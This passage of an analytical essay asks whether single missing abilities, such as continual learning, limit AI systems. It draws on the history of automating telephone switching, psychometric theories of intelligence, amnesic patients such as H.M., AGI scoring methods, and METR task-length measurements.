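A firm that buys one machine loses money, but a firm that buys three doubles what it has left after paying for them, so automation comes in bundles. If machine quality rises slowly from zero, this firm automates nothing until quality reaches about 0.96, then automates three tasks at once. Someone who saw only the firm's purchases might think a breakthrough had just happened. The example exaggerates the gains, since spending twice as long on a task rarely makes the result twice as good, but bundling can also occur with smaller gains.

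Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. Forecasts of job losses that simply add up the tasks AI can do will therefore be too high when tasks are complements. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The United States now has more radiologists, and their pay has risen. Jones attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans. That fits the model, though growing demand for scans could have had the same effect.

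In this model, the worker does whatever the machine can't. An AI that could not learn from months of experience might still raise output considerably if a person handled the parts of the job that depended on such experience and had more time for them. The missing ability would still limit what the two could produce together.

The effect of automation on demand for workers depends largely on how much of their job the machine takes over. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast a tool that files expense reports for academic economists with the automatic telephone switch. The expense tool frees economists to do more economics, and demand for them may even rise. The switch did most of a telephone operator's work, and demand for operators fell sharply.

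### Ninety years of telephone switching

That fall took a long time. Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and replaced its last local operators on Santa Catalina Island, off California, in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) investigates why AT&T took so long.

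The delay was partly because the early telephone switches were not good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators did. Automatic switching did not match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. The 1889 invention was closer to a working prototype than to a finished component, so slow adoption does not explain all of the first thirty years of delay.

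The other difficulty was that operators did much more than connect calls. They timed each call and wrote its billing ticket, looked up numbers, helped callers who had trouble and passed on emergency calls. An automatic exchange needed another way to do each of these things. It also needed new telephones and directories, different wiring and sometimes a new building, and AT&T had to teach its customers to dial.

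Telephone numbers were also an obstacle to automatic dialing. In large cities, callers asked the operator for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and they could not dial a name. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the digits on the dial, so that callers could dial the first letters of the exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without these letters. An engineer listing the components of an automatic telephone system in 1889 could easily have missed them.

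They call switching an "integral task", one that many other activities depend on. In their simple model, each activity, such as billing, involves its own task as well as switching, and costs are lower when both use the same kind of technology. If the mismatch costs more than automatic switching saves, automating only the switching loses money, even if the equipment is free. The firm has to change everything together or wait, much like the firm in the table that gains nothing from a single machine.

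Telephone companies changed their workforce along with their equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross compared census records from 1910 to 1940 for cities of up to 100,000 people, before and after each city's first switch to dial. The number of operators fell by nearly half. The companies hired more mechanics, electrical engineers and managers, and kept operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

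By 1930, 32 percent of AT&T's system used dial telephones, and by 1940, 60 percent did. The remaining delay depended more on the size of towns. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so an exchange area with 45,000 subscribers has over a billion. Operators found calls increasingly hard to manage in big cities, but a few operators could easily serve a small town, where an automatic exchange saved little. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some automatic switching, compared with 7 percent of those outside the largest 500.

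AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and competition might have made it move faster. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that regulation explains the delay, because regulation rewarded investment in equipment, and AT&T had plenty of money and made its own switches. Still, this is one company and one technology, chosen partly because the process was so slow. Hybrid seed corn, which farmers could plant without changing much else, spread quickly wherever it suited local conditions.

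People kept making telephone calls while AT&T was working on this. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of telephones in the United States grew about tenfold and the number of calls about sixfold. Operators connected most calls by hand for much of that time, and by 1930 the industry employed nearly 190,000 of them. Automatic switching mattered most where operators were becoming too expensive or too hard to hire.

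## Evidence from human minds: test scores and memory loss

Psychological studies provide better evidence than wages and prices do about whether one failed ability would disable the rest of a mind. Psychologists have given sets of mental tests to large numbers of people for over a century and have studied patients who lost one ability through surgery or injury.

### Why test scores go together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, such as defining words and mentally rotating shapes. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and hundreds of studies have found it since. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, can summarize these correlations with a single general factor, g. This factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in scores on a varied set of tests (Kovacs and Conway, *Process Overlap Theory*, 2016).

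A general factor such as g follows mathematically whenever all the correlations among a set of tests are positive, whatever causes them. Finding g therefore doesn't show that everyone uses the same ability on every test, as many people assume. It also describes differences between people, not how one mind works. In Kovacs and Conway's example, the last survivor of a meteor strike could still think but would have no g, because there would be nobody left to compare them with.

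The correlations also fit opposite views of how abilities combine. In a commentary on the paper, Detterman, Petersen and Frey simulated 2,500 people, each with nine mental components whose levels were drawn independently at random. Each of nine tests used the same three central components plus two others, and a person's score was the level of the weakest of the five. The test scores had an average correlation of 0.65.

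If each score were instead the sum of the same five components, strength in one could fully make up for weakness in another. The correlation between two such scores would equal the share of components they have in common. Half the pairs of tests share three components and the other half share four, so the average correlation would be 0.70. A strict weak-link rule and a rule with no weak links therefore produce almost the same result.

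They do differ in how strongly scores correlate among low and high scorers. In the simulation, the average correlation was 0.51 among people with below-average overall scores and 0.27 among the rest, because a very bad central component lowers every score at once. With sums, the correlations would be equal in both halves. Real test scores often correlate more strongly among low scorers. Of six studies cited by one group of critics, Kovacs and Conway count four that found this pattern. This is some evidence for weak links, but other commentators consider the effect small, and a test that is too easy for high scorers could also produce it.

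Correlations also may not reveal a necessary component if everyone tested has it. Kovacs and Conway describe a puzzle in which the solver must notice that some triangles come in three colors. Among people with normal sight, differences in color vision would explain almost none of the differences in scores. But a completely color-blind person who solved the rest of the puzzle would still have to guess among three answers.

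Conversely, two abilities can be correlated even if neither depends on the other. People who score well on verbal tests also tend to score well on spatial tests, but brain damage can destroy one ability and leave the other intact. To find out what happens when an ability falls to zero, researchers have to study people who have lost it.

### A bottleneck in the mind

Kovacs and Conway explain the correlations with something close to a weak-link model. In their process overlap theory, each test question requires some processes specific to its subject, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some general "executive" processes. The executive processes include keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and suppressing a tempting wrong answer.

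In one of their examples, the solver has to find the next number after 2, 4, 8. Most people think of 16, but the choices are 9, 12, 14 and 20. The solver has to give up on doubling and look for another rule, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. Someone who is good at arithmetic but can't stop looking for 16 will fail. The same weakness lowers that person's scores on verbal and spatial tests, which is why the theory predicts that scores on all these tests are positively correlated.

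The theory includes a formula for the chance that a person answers a question correctly. Each group of related processes, or domain, has its own chance of success, and the formula multiplies these chances:

P = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_D, with Pₗ = 1/(1 + e^(−Sₗ))

Sₗ is the sum of the person's strengths in each process of domain l, minus the question's difficulty, all multiplied by a number for how sharply the question separates strong from weak people. Strength in one process can therefore make up for weakness in another process of the same domain, but not for weakness in a different domain, because a low chance of success in any domain limits the whole product. This is Kremer's formula with the q's replaced by chances of success.

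Psychologists call this a noncompensatory model. A compensatory model adds the domain totals and then converts the sum into a probability. The table compares the two models for three people with the same overall total but different balances of executive and verbal strength.

| Executive total | Verbal total | Chance if domains multiply | Chance if domains add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 78% | 98% |
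| 0 | 4 | 49% | 98% |
| −2 | 6 | 12% | 98% |

No amount of verbal strength would raise the third person's chance above 12 percent in the multiplying model.

Experiments by John Duncan and colleagues illustrate executive failure. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one stream, until a symbol told them which stream to watch for the rest of the trial. Some people could repeat the instructions correctly before and after the task but ignored the symbol during it. Almost everyone who scored more than 15 points below average on a reasoning test did this, and hardly anyone who scored above average did. The people who made this error performed normally when the experimenters pointed it out after each trial, so a reminder from outside was enough to get around the bottleneck.

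Even if the theory is right, it doesn't make any one process necessary for everything. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021), a later statement of the theory, says explicitly that there is no single process that every question on every test requires. Different questions use different processes from the executive group.

### Tests and criticism of the theory

If executive processes are a bottleneck, people who are good at them should also be good at fluid reasoning (reasoning about unfamiliar problems). The results are mixed. A 2006 study by Naomi Friedman and colleagues found that the ability to update information held in mind correlated with fluid reasoning at 0.64. The correlations for resisting a habitual response (0.29) and switching between tasks (0.13) were not statistically significant. Kovacs and Conway concede that these two results don't fit their theory,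 but cite four studies in which control of attention correlated with fluid reasoning at 0.45 to 0.77.

Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, tried to separate executive processes from speed. They used data on 237 young adults who had taken four reasoning tests and twelve timed tasks. In one task, people named the color of a printed word, which takes longer when the word names a different color. The extra time measures how well a person resists distraction, while the overall time also reflects general speed.

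The executive measures correlated with fluid reasoning at only 0.02 to −0.22, and general speed at −0.17 to −0.36. (A negative correlation means that slower people reasoned less well.) This counts against the theory's choice of bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about whether a bottleneck exists, because Frischkorn and von Bastian did not test whether processes multiply or add up. Also, nearly all of their participants had finished high school, and a bottleneck process should matter least among people who rarely fail at it.

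An experiment can test this more directly by weakening one mental process in the same people. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023), researchers kept different parts of participants' working memory busy while they solved reasoning puzzles. Scores fell when the extra load was on executive control, but not when it was on short-term storage of words or images. So reasoning depends more on executive control than on storage, at least on these puzzles. However, the load only weakened executive control and didn't remove it.

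In another commentary, Kan, Kievit and van der Maas question which weaknesses people can make up for. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Spain can't work it out by concentrating harder, and nobody can play chess without knowing the rules. In both cases the missing component is specific knowledge. But great expertise can make up for poor executive control, since a very drunk grandmaster can beat amateurs in a noisy café while discussing politics. Kan and colleagues also simulated a version of the theory in which all the processes add up, and it reproduced the pattern of correlations the theory predicts.

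Whether a weakness is fatal depends on the task, as in the chess example and the earlier comparison of chip factories and gardens. A single formula for all mental work is therefore probably too simple, and test scores alone are unlikely to show which formula suits which task.

### The patient who stopped forming memories

The closest thing to a human experiment on continual learning is amnesia after damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe. The best-known patient is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. His seizures began when he was 10, and by his twenties they had left him unable to work. On September 1, 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, reaching back 8 centimeters from their tips, in an operation Scoville called "frankly experimental".

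The seizures became less severe, but H.M. could no longer recognize the hospital staff or find the bathroom. He had also lost some memories from the three years before the operation, though older ones seemed intact. In *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, Scoville and Milner (1957) reported an IQ of 104 shortly before the operation and 112 about 20 months after it. They suggest the IQ rose because he was less drowsy. They found no deficit in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning, but he scored 67 on a memory scale on which 100 is average.

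They also tested other patients who had had similar operations, mostly for severe mental illness. The table gives results for the six who had operations on both sides and complete scores.

| Patient | Tissue removed, measured from the tip | IQ after operation | Memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | 8 cm | 112 | 67 |
| D.C. | 5.5 cm | 122 | 70 |
| M.B. | 8 cm | 78 | 60 |
| M.R. | 5 cm | 123 | 81 |
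| A.Z. | 5 cm | 96 | 84 |
| I.S. | 4 cm, sparing the hippocampus | 122 | 125 |

D.C. and I.S. had the same IQ, but their memory scores differed by 55 points. D.C., a doctor, could describe his medical training in minute detail. He had been in his current hospital for six weeks but thought he had arrived the night before. He didn't recognize two of his own drawings half an hour after making them.

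High intelligence with severe amnesia also occurs in people who did not have these operations. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* describes seven people with damage to both hippocampi whose IQs ranged from 99 to 112 and whose only mental impairment was in memory. H.M.'s IQ was 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71 or 72, according to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, although that study also concerns language problems his IQ did not reveal.

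An amnesic person can do well on an IQ test partly because the test doesn't depend on remembering recent events. Each question contains most of the information needed to answer it, and the rest is knowledge that most adults learned long ago. H.M. could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, or for several minutes if it was simple and nobody distracted him, which is long enough for most questions. A normal IQ therefore shows that reasoning can survive without new lasting memories, but not that people can manage other tasks without them.

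H.M. could not compensate for his memory loss on his own. Ten months after his family moved a few blocks along the same street, he still didn't know the new address, and his family could not trust him to find his way home alone. He read the same magazines repeatedly without finding them familiar. Half an hour after lunch, he didn't remember eating. His mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was even if he had used it the day before. He needed someone to give him this kind of help for the rest of his life, and he lived with his parents, then with a relative, and finally in a nursing home.

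His seizures never stopped completely, so amnesia was not the only reason he needed care. But most of the daily failures Scoville and Milner describe are failures to remember. Notes might have helped with some of them, but he would have had to remember that the notes existed and when to look at them.

He could still learn some things. In later experiments, Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he didn't remember having done it before. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he also learned the layout of his house by walking through it every day. In the 1960s he had a sheltered job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard display frames. After six months he could do the job but still couldn't describe it.

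### Children who learned facts but forgot events

H.M. already knew how to talk, read and find his way around the world when he lost his memory. A child with the same injury still has to learn most of this. If all learning depended on the hippocampus, such a child should never acquire much language or general knowledge.

In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who showed otherwise. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, a critical review from 2020, dates their injuries to birth, age 4 and age 9, although later papers place the second injury at birth too. Their hippocampi were between 43 and 61 percent of normal size, and the surrounding brain tissue seemed unaffected. All three had great difficulty remembering events. Yet they reached normal levels of intelligence, literacy and general knowledge, according to *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, a 2025 study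 of another patient.

One of the three, Jon, has taken part in research for decades. He attended a normal school until he was 18 and had a verbal IQ of 108, according to *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*. He was very bad at recalling things without help but scored normally on some tests that only required recognizing them. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes the puzzle of how such patients forget the events of their lives but still form general knowledge that spans those events.

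The 2020 review questions whether this learning is as normal as the 1997 paper suggested. Another boy, known as C.C., became amnesic at age 10 after an injury that affected several parts of his brain. Five years later his vocabulary had grown, but far less than normal. Some researchers think the hippocampus stores events and contributes little to learning facts. Others think it supports both, and point out that adults with hippocampal damage usually have trouble with both. A young brain may also be able to learn in ways that an adult brain can't. Whatever the explanation, these children learned facts without needing to remember the events in which they learned them.

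Their knowledge didn't make them independent. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that children with this condition lose their belongings, get lost in familiar places and can't give a reliable account of their day. They rely heavily on relatives and teachers, and as adolescents they can't become as independent as their peers. Jon had difficulty working and became a gardener's assistant.

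### Which kinds of need the cases support

Whether someone with amnesia can have general intelligence depends on the definition. Scoville and Milner wrote of H.M.'s "good general intelligence", and few people would deny that Jon has it too. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues requires a full score on all ten of its abilities, so H.M.'s deficit in long-term memory storage would be enough to disqualify him. The patients show that this definition is stricter than the way psychologists ordinarily speak of intelligent people, though they can't show that it is wrong.

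The evidence that people need memory to function is much stronger. H.M. couldn't live alone or do any job that required him to know what had happened the day before, despite above-average reasoning. The children's cases support a narrower claim, because the children needed memory for events to manage their own lives but could become literate and finish school without it. Memory therefore has several components, and a person can lose one without losing all the others. Treating continual learning as a single item in a forecast could be a mistake for the same reason.

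We can learn little from either case about how much the economy needs the kind of memory that H.M. and Jon lacked. Both men had only simple jobs, but no firm had a reason to reorganize its work around one man with amnesia. Firms would have much more reason to reorganize around an AI system they could copy thousands of times.

Comparing these patients with AI models is risky for other reasons too. H.M. had already learned for 27 years, much as a language model has already been trained, so his case shows what a mind can do once most of its learning is over, but not that a mind could reach that point without lasting memory. The children's cases don't show this either, because the children kept learning facts throughout childhood and still had part of each hippocampus.

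In some ways H.M. seems more limited than a model with fixed weights. He could hold very little in mind at once, while a model's input can be very long. Software can also save notes automatically and add them to the model's input before every task, so using them doesn't depend on remembering that they exist. But H.M. could still acquire skills through practice, which a model with fixed weights can't do beyond what fits in its input or its notes. Brains and language models also store and retrieve information in very different ways, so an injury like H.M.'s may have no close equivalent in a model.

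## Evidence from AI tests: uneven ability profiles and how they are combined

H.M. scored well on almost every mental test and very badly on one kind. AI models have even more uneven ability profiles (sets of scores for different abilities), and researchers disagree about how to turn a profile into a single number. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 57 percent by one method and 24 percent by another, from almost the same test results. The methods differ in how much they let strong abilities make up for a missing one.

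### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues based their October 2025 definition of AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities drawn from a century of factor analysis. The theory puts general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and leaves out physical ones such as touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten equally because nobody knows which abilities matter most in AI. Reasoning scores predict people's other scores well, but they need not do so for machines.

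| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top grade in US Advanced Placement exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Say where the stove is after a video tour of a kitchen | 2 | 4 |
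| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Answer factual questions without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

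Many of the points depend on reaching a pass mark, so a zero can mean "not good enough" as well as "absent". GPT-5 got neither of the two points for visual reasoning, which require at least 80 percent on each of several tests. Yet on part of one of those tests it scored 70.8 percent, where people average 88.9, according to Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. (Adam Khoja is one of the definition's authors.)

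Many educated people would also fall short of full marks, which require multivariable calculus and a score in the top tenth of the population on a reasoning test. An adult who never learned calculus would lose points, but few people would say they lacked general intelligence. So at least some of the points measure things that general intelligence, in the ordinary sense, doesn't require.

The tests of long-term memory storage take place in a new session, mostly after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In one, the system learns a cipher and must later encrypt a message with it. In another, a user asks for the Oxford comma, and a week later the system should still use it without a reminder. Testers have to switch off external tools, such as internet search, but it is unclear from the rules whether a product's notes about its users also count as a tool. A chatbot with good notes might therefore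 pass or fail many of these tests depending on how the grader interprets the rules.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose seven points in reasoning and six each in mathematics and hearing, but did not rise in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. This fits the weak-link argument's claim that abilities improve at different rates. But memory storage accounts for only 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. By this definition, AI in 2025 lacked parts of many abilities, although Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to supply most of them and thought only memory storage needed a breakthrough.

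These scores are now out of date. The definition's website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the scores from the original study. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that tracks the whole industry's progress by this definition, but no full profile of a 2026 model seems to have replaced the old ones. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected the later GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when run in software that let it act as an agent, but doubted that it would reach 100 percent on every ability.

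Newer models still have uneven profiles, at least on other tests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, including 97.6 percent on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 72.6 percent on a test of ordinary computer use. According to the paper, nobody has directly evaluated this model on some abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

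### Strengths that hide weaknesses, and the reverse

One ability can compensate for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues object to using long inputs in place of memory, and they make a similar objection to internet search. A model that looks up facts makes fewer mistakes, but in their view this hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no growing store of its own private experience. Search can make up for poor recall quite well, since people also look things up. It helps much less with the lack of stored experience, because a user's earlier conversations aren't on the internet.

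A weak ability can also hide a strong one. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes, when the testers described the shapes in words instead of showing the pictures. With the descriptions, the models did better than most people. They could reason well enough to solve the puzzles, but they couldn't see the pictures well enough to apply that reasoning.

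The ten scores therefore measure overlapping abilities, not ten separate components. Following a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and working memory. Poor vision lowered GPT-5's scores for visual processing, working memory and speed, and probably for reasoning. Better vision could raise all four, so counting low scores would overstate how many separate problems remain.

### A stricter average

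Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the ten scores allows strengths to hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues had given the same warning, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Fourati proposes a different total, based on the power mean, in which weak abilities count for more as the exponent p falls. Fourati

1. calculates the power mean of the ten scores for every p from −1 to 1;
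2. plots the results as a curve;
3. takes the average height of the curve, which he calls the area under the curve.

A system with full marks in everything gets 100 percent. GPT-4 gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets 24. (Fourati used slightly earlier scores, which give GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58.)

The trouble is GPT-5's zero for memory storage. When one score is zero, the power mean is also zero for every p from 0 down. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, or floor, of one millionth of full marks. Multiplying GPT-5's other nine scores together as fractions gives 0.0073, so with a floor of f its geometric mean (p = 0) is

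(0.0073 × f)^(1/10)

Raising the floor a thousandfold doubles the result. The table uses the published scores that add up to 57 and gives every result as a percentage.

| Floor, as a share of full marks | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| One millionth | 15 | 0.001 | 23 |
| One thousandth | 31 | 1 | 28 |
| One hundredth | 39 | 9 | 36 |

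Fourati's table gives a geometric mean of 16 percent, calculated from the earlier scores. We can't tell from the tests which row is right, because a model that fails every memory test might have a thousandth of an adult's memory or none, and it would get the same score either way.

The area under the curve changes less than the geometric mean does because most of the area comes from values of p above 0, where strengths can make up for a completely missing ability. Fourati set out to avoid assuming that they can, yet with his floor these values contribute about 97 percent of GPT-5's area. A system with nine perfect scores and no memory storage would get about 38 percent, nearly all of it also from values of p above 0.

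The result also depends on how the abilities are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* explains that older versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treat long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. GPT-5 scored 0 percent on storage and 40 percent on retrieval, so the combined ability would score 20 percent. The profile would then have nine scores and no zero, and the area under the curve would rise from 23 to 54 percent. To show the effect of fixing a bottleneck, Fourati simulates a future model whose only improvement is a rise in memory storage from 0 to 30 percent. This also raises the area to about 54 percent, so merging the two abilities changes the measure about as much as the simulated improvement in memory does.

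Dividing the abilities more finely, by contrast, lowers the scores. Fourati applies the geometric mean within each ability and finds that GPT-5's reasoning drops from 70 percent to 19, mainly because of its zero on the card-sorting task, while hearing drops from 60 to nearly zero. He concludes that even 24 percent is probably too high. But almost everyone would score zero on something if the list were long enough. A tone-deaf person, for example, might get zero for musical judgment, and the same calculation would put that person's hearing near zero too.

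A low score can also simply mean that a test is hard. Fourati applies his method to 17 well-known AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an area of 67 percent. On the same benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has an ordinary average of 58 percent but a harmonic mean of only 11 percent, mainly because it scored 1 percent on a set of very difficult contest mathematics problems. Without that benchmark, its harmonic mean would be 28 percent. Very few educated adults could solve those problems, so failing at them can hardly be a crippling weakness.

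In support of the measure, Fourati points out that versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles, which is closer to the measure's 24 percent for GPT-5 than to 58 percent. GPT-4 scored 6 percent on another hard benchmark, close to the measure's 7 percent. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, and two near matches could easily be chance.

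Fourati's range may also be too lenient for someone who believes in strict weak links, because it stops at p = −1, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 for the tasks in an economy, which corresponds to p of about −2.3. Nobody has shown that abilities in a mind are as hard to substitute for one another as those tasks, but if they were, GPT-5 would score below 3 percent with any floor in the table.

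The choice of average affects how close AGI seems more than when it arrives. No ability can score above 100, so the ordinary average reaches 100 only when all ten abilities do, and then every other average is 100 too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore reads the definition as requiring human-level performance across the whole profile. The choice does matter for lower targets. Khoja, for example, gave an even chance of a score above 95 percent by the end of 2028. A system that scored 100 on the other nine abilities could pass 95 on the ordinary average with just over 50 for memory storage. If the minimum were used instead, every ability would have to score above 95.

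### A common factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79 percent for the most advanced models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90 percent, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks. In people, the corresponding factor, called g, usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent.

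Not every analysis finds one dominant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. It also describes a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in which a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation and a second factor covered reading, writing and specialized knowledge. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tested 83 models on creative tasks, found a creativity factor that remained after the effect of reasoning ability was removed.

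A strong common factor is compatible with uneven profiles because, like g in people, it only describes differences between those tested. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in vision. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet all three models are much worse at vision.

The factor also doesn't show that abilities depend on one another, because developers usually train newer models with more computing power and data, which improves many abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which benchmark scores closely tracked the computing power used in training. The choice of benchmarks matters too, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes that many popular ones measure much the same thing.

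Shared causes like these make abilities more likely to arrive together, but the common factor is evidence of this only for abilities that the benchmarks cover. If every model scores zero on an ability, its scores can't correlate with anything, so it can't appear in a factor analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, for example, even though GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's.

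### Whether low scores predict failure

Every way of combining the scores in a profile assumes an answer to the weak-link question, so the combined score can't be evidence for that answer. To estimate p instead of choosing it, researchers would need many systems with known profiles and a record of how well each one does whole jobs, such as running a firm's accounts for a month. Weak-link effects are strong if the lowest score predicts success better than the average does, but not if the average predicts it just as well. The systems would have to be free to use workarounds and would have to differ in the ability being studied. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, for example, could not show how much memory storage matters, because they don't differ in it.

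Benchmark studies have only begun to test predictions of this kind. *One Capability or Many?* measures how well benchmarks fit the common factor and how well they predict other results, and reports that the two measures disagree for benchmarks of economic work. A score's correlation with other test scores is therefore an unreliable guide to what it predicts.

Comparing a model with itself avoids some of these problems, because only one thing changes. For example, the same models scored higher on the same Raven's matrices puzzles when words replaced the pictures, which shows that vision was a weak link and the description a workaround. Short-term memory may be another weak link that can be worked around, since AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between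 requests.

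## Evidence from long AI tasks: errors that multiply over many steps

Long tasks test the O-ring formula more directly than ability profiles do, with steps in place of Kremer's workers. In a long task, such as finding a fault in a program, one wrong step can spoil all the work after it, whereas a wrong answer in a test made up of separate questions loses one mark.

### From accuracy to length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, never corrects a mistake, and makes its mistakes independently of one another, as Kremer's formula assumes. It then completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

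H = ln s / ln p

The table gives the number of steps for three success rates.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, H is nearly proportional to 1/(1 − p), so halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to a test score but makes the feasible task ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. If the task length at 50 percent success doubles every year, starting from one step, accuracy per step rises from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and then 96 percent, so the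 yearly gain shrinks from 21 points to 4.

### METR's time horizons

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so the nonprofit METR measures their length by how long they take people. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers

1. pay skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed;
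2. have an AI agent (a model with software that lets it use tools and take many steps) attempt each task six times;
3. fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time;
4. find the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent, which they call the 50 percent time horizon.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are. The agent usually works much faster than a person and needs less than two hours.

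From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

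The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter.

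The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### The half-life model

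In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The 50 percent horizon would then be like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent that completes one day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. This is the chain formula with minutes in place of steps.

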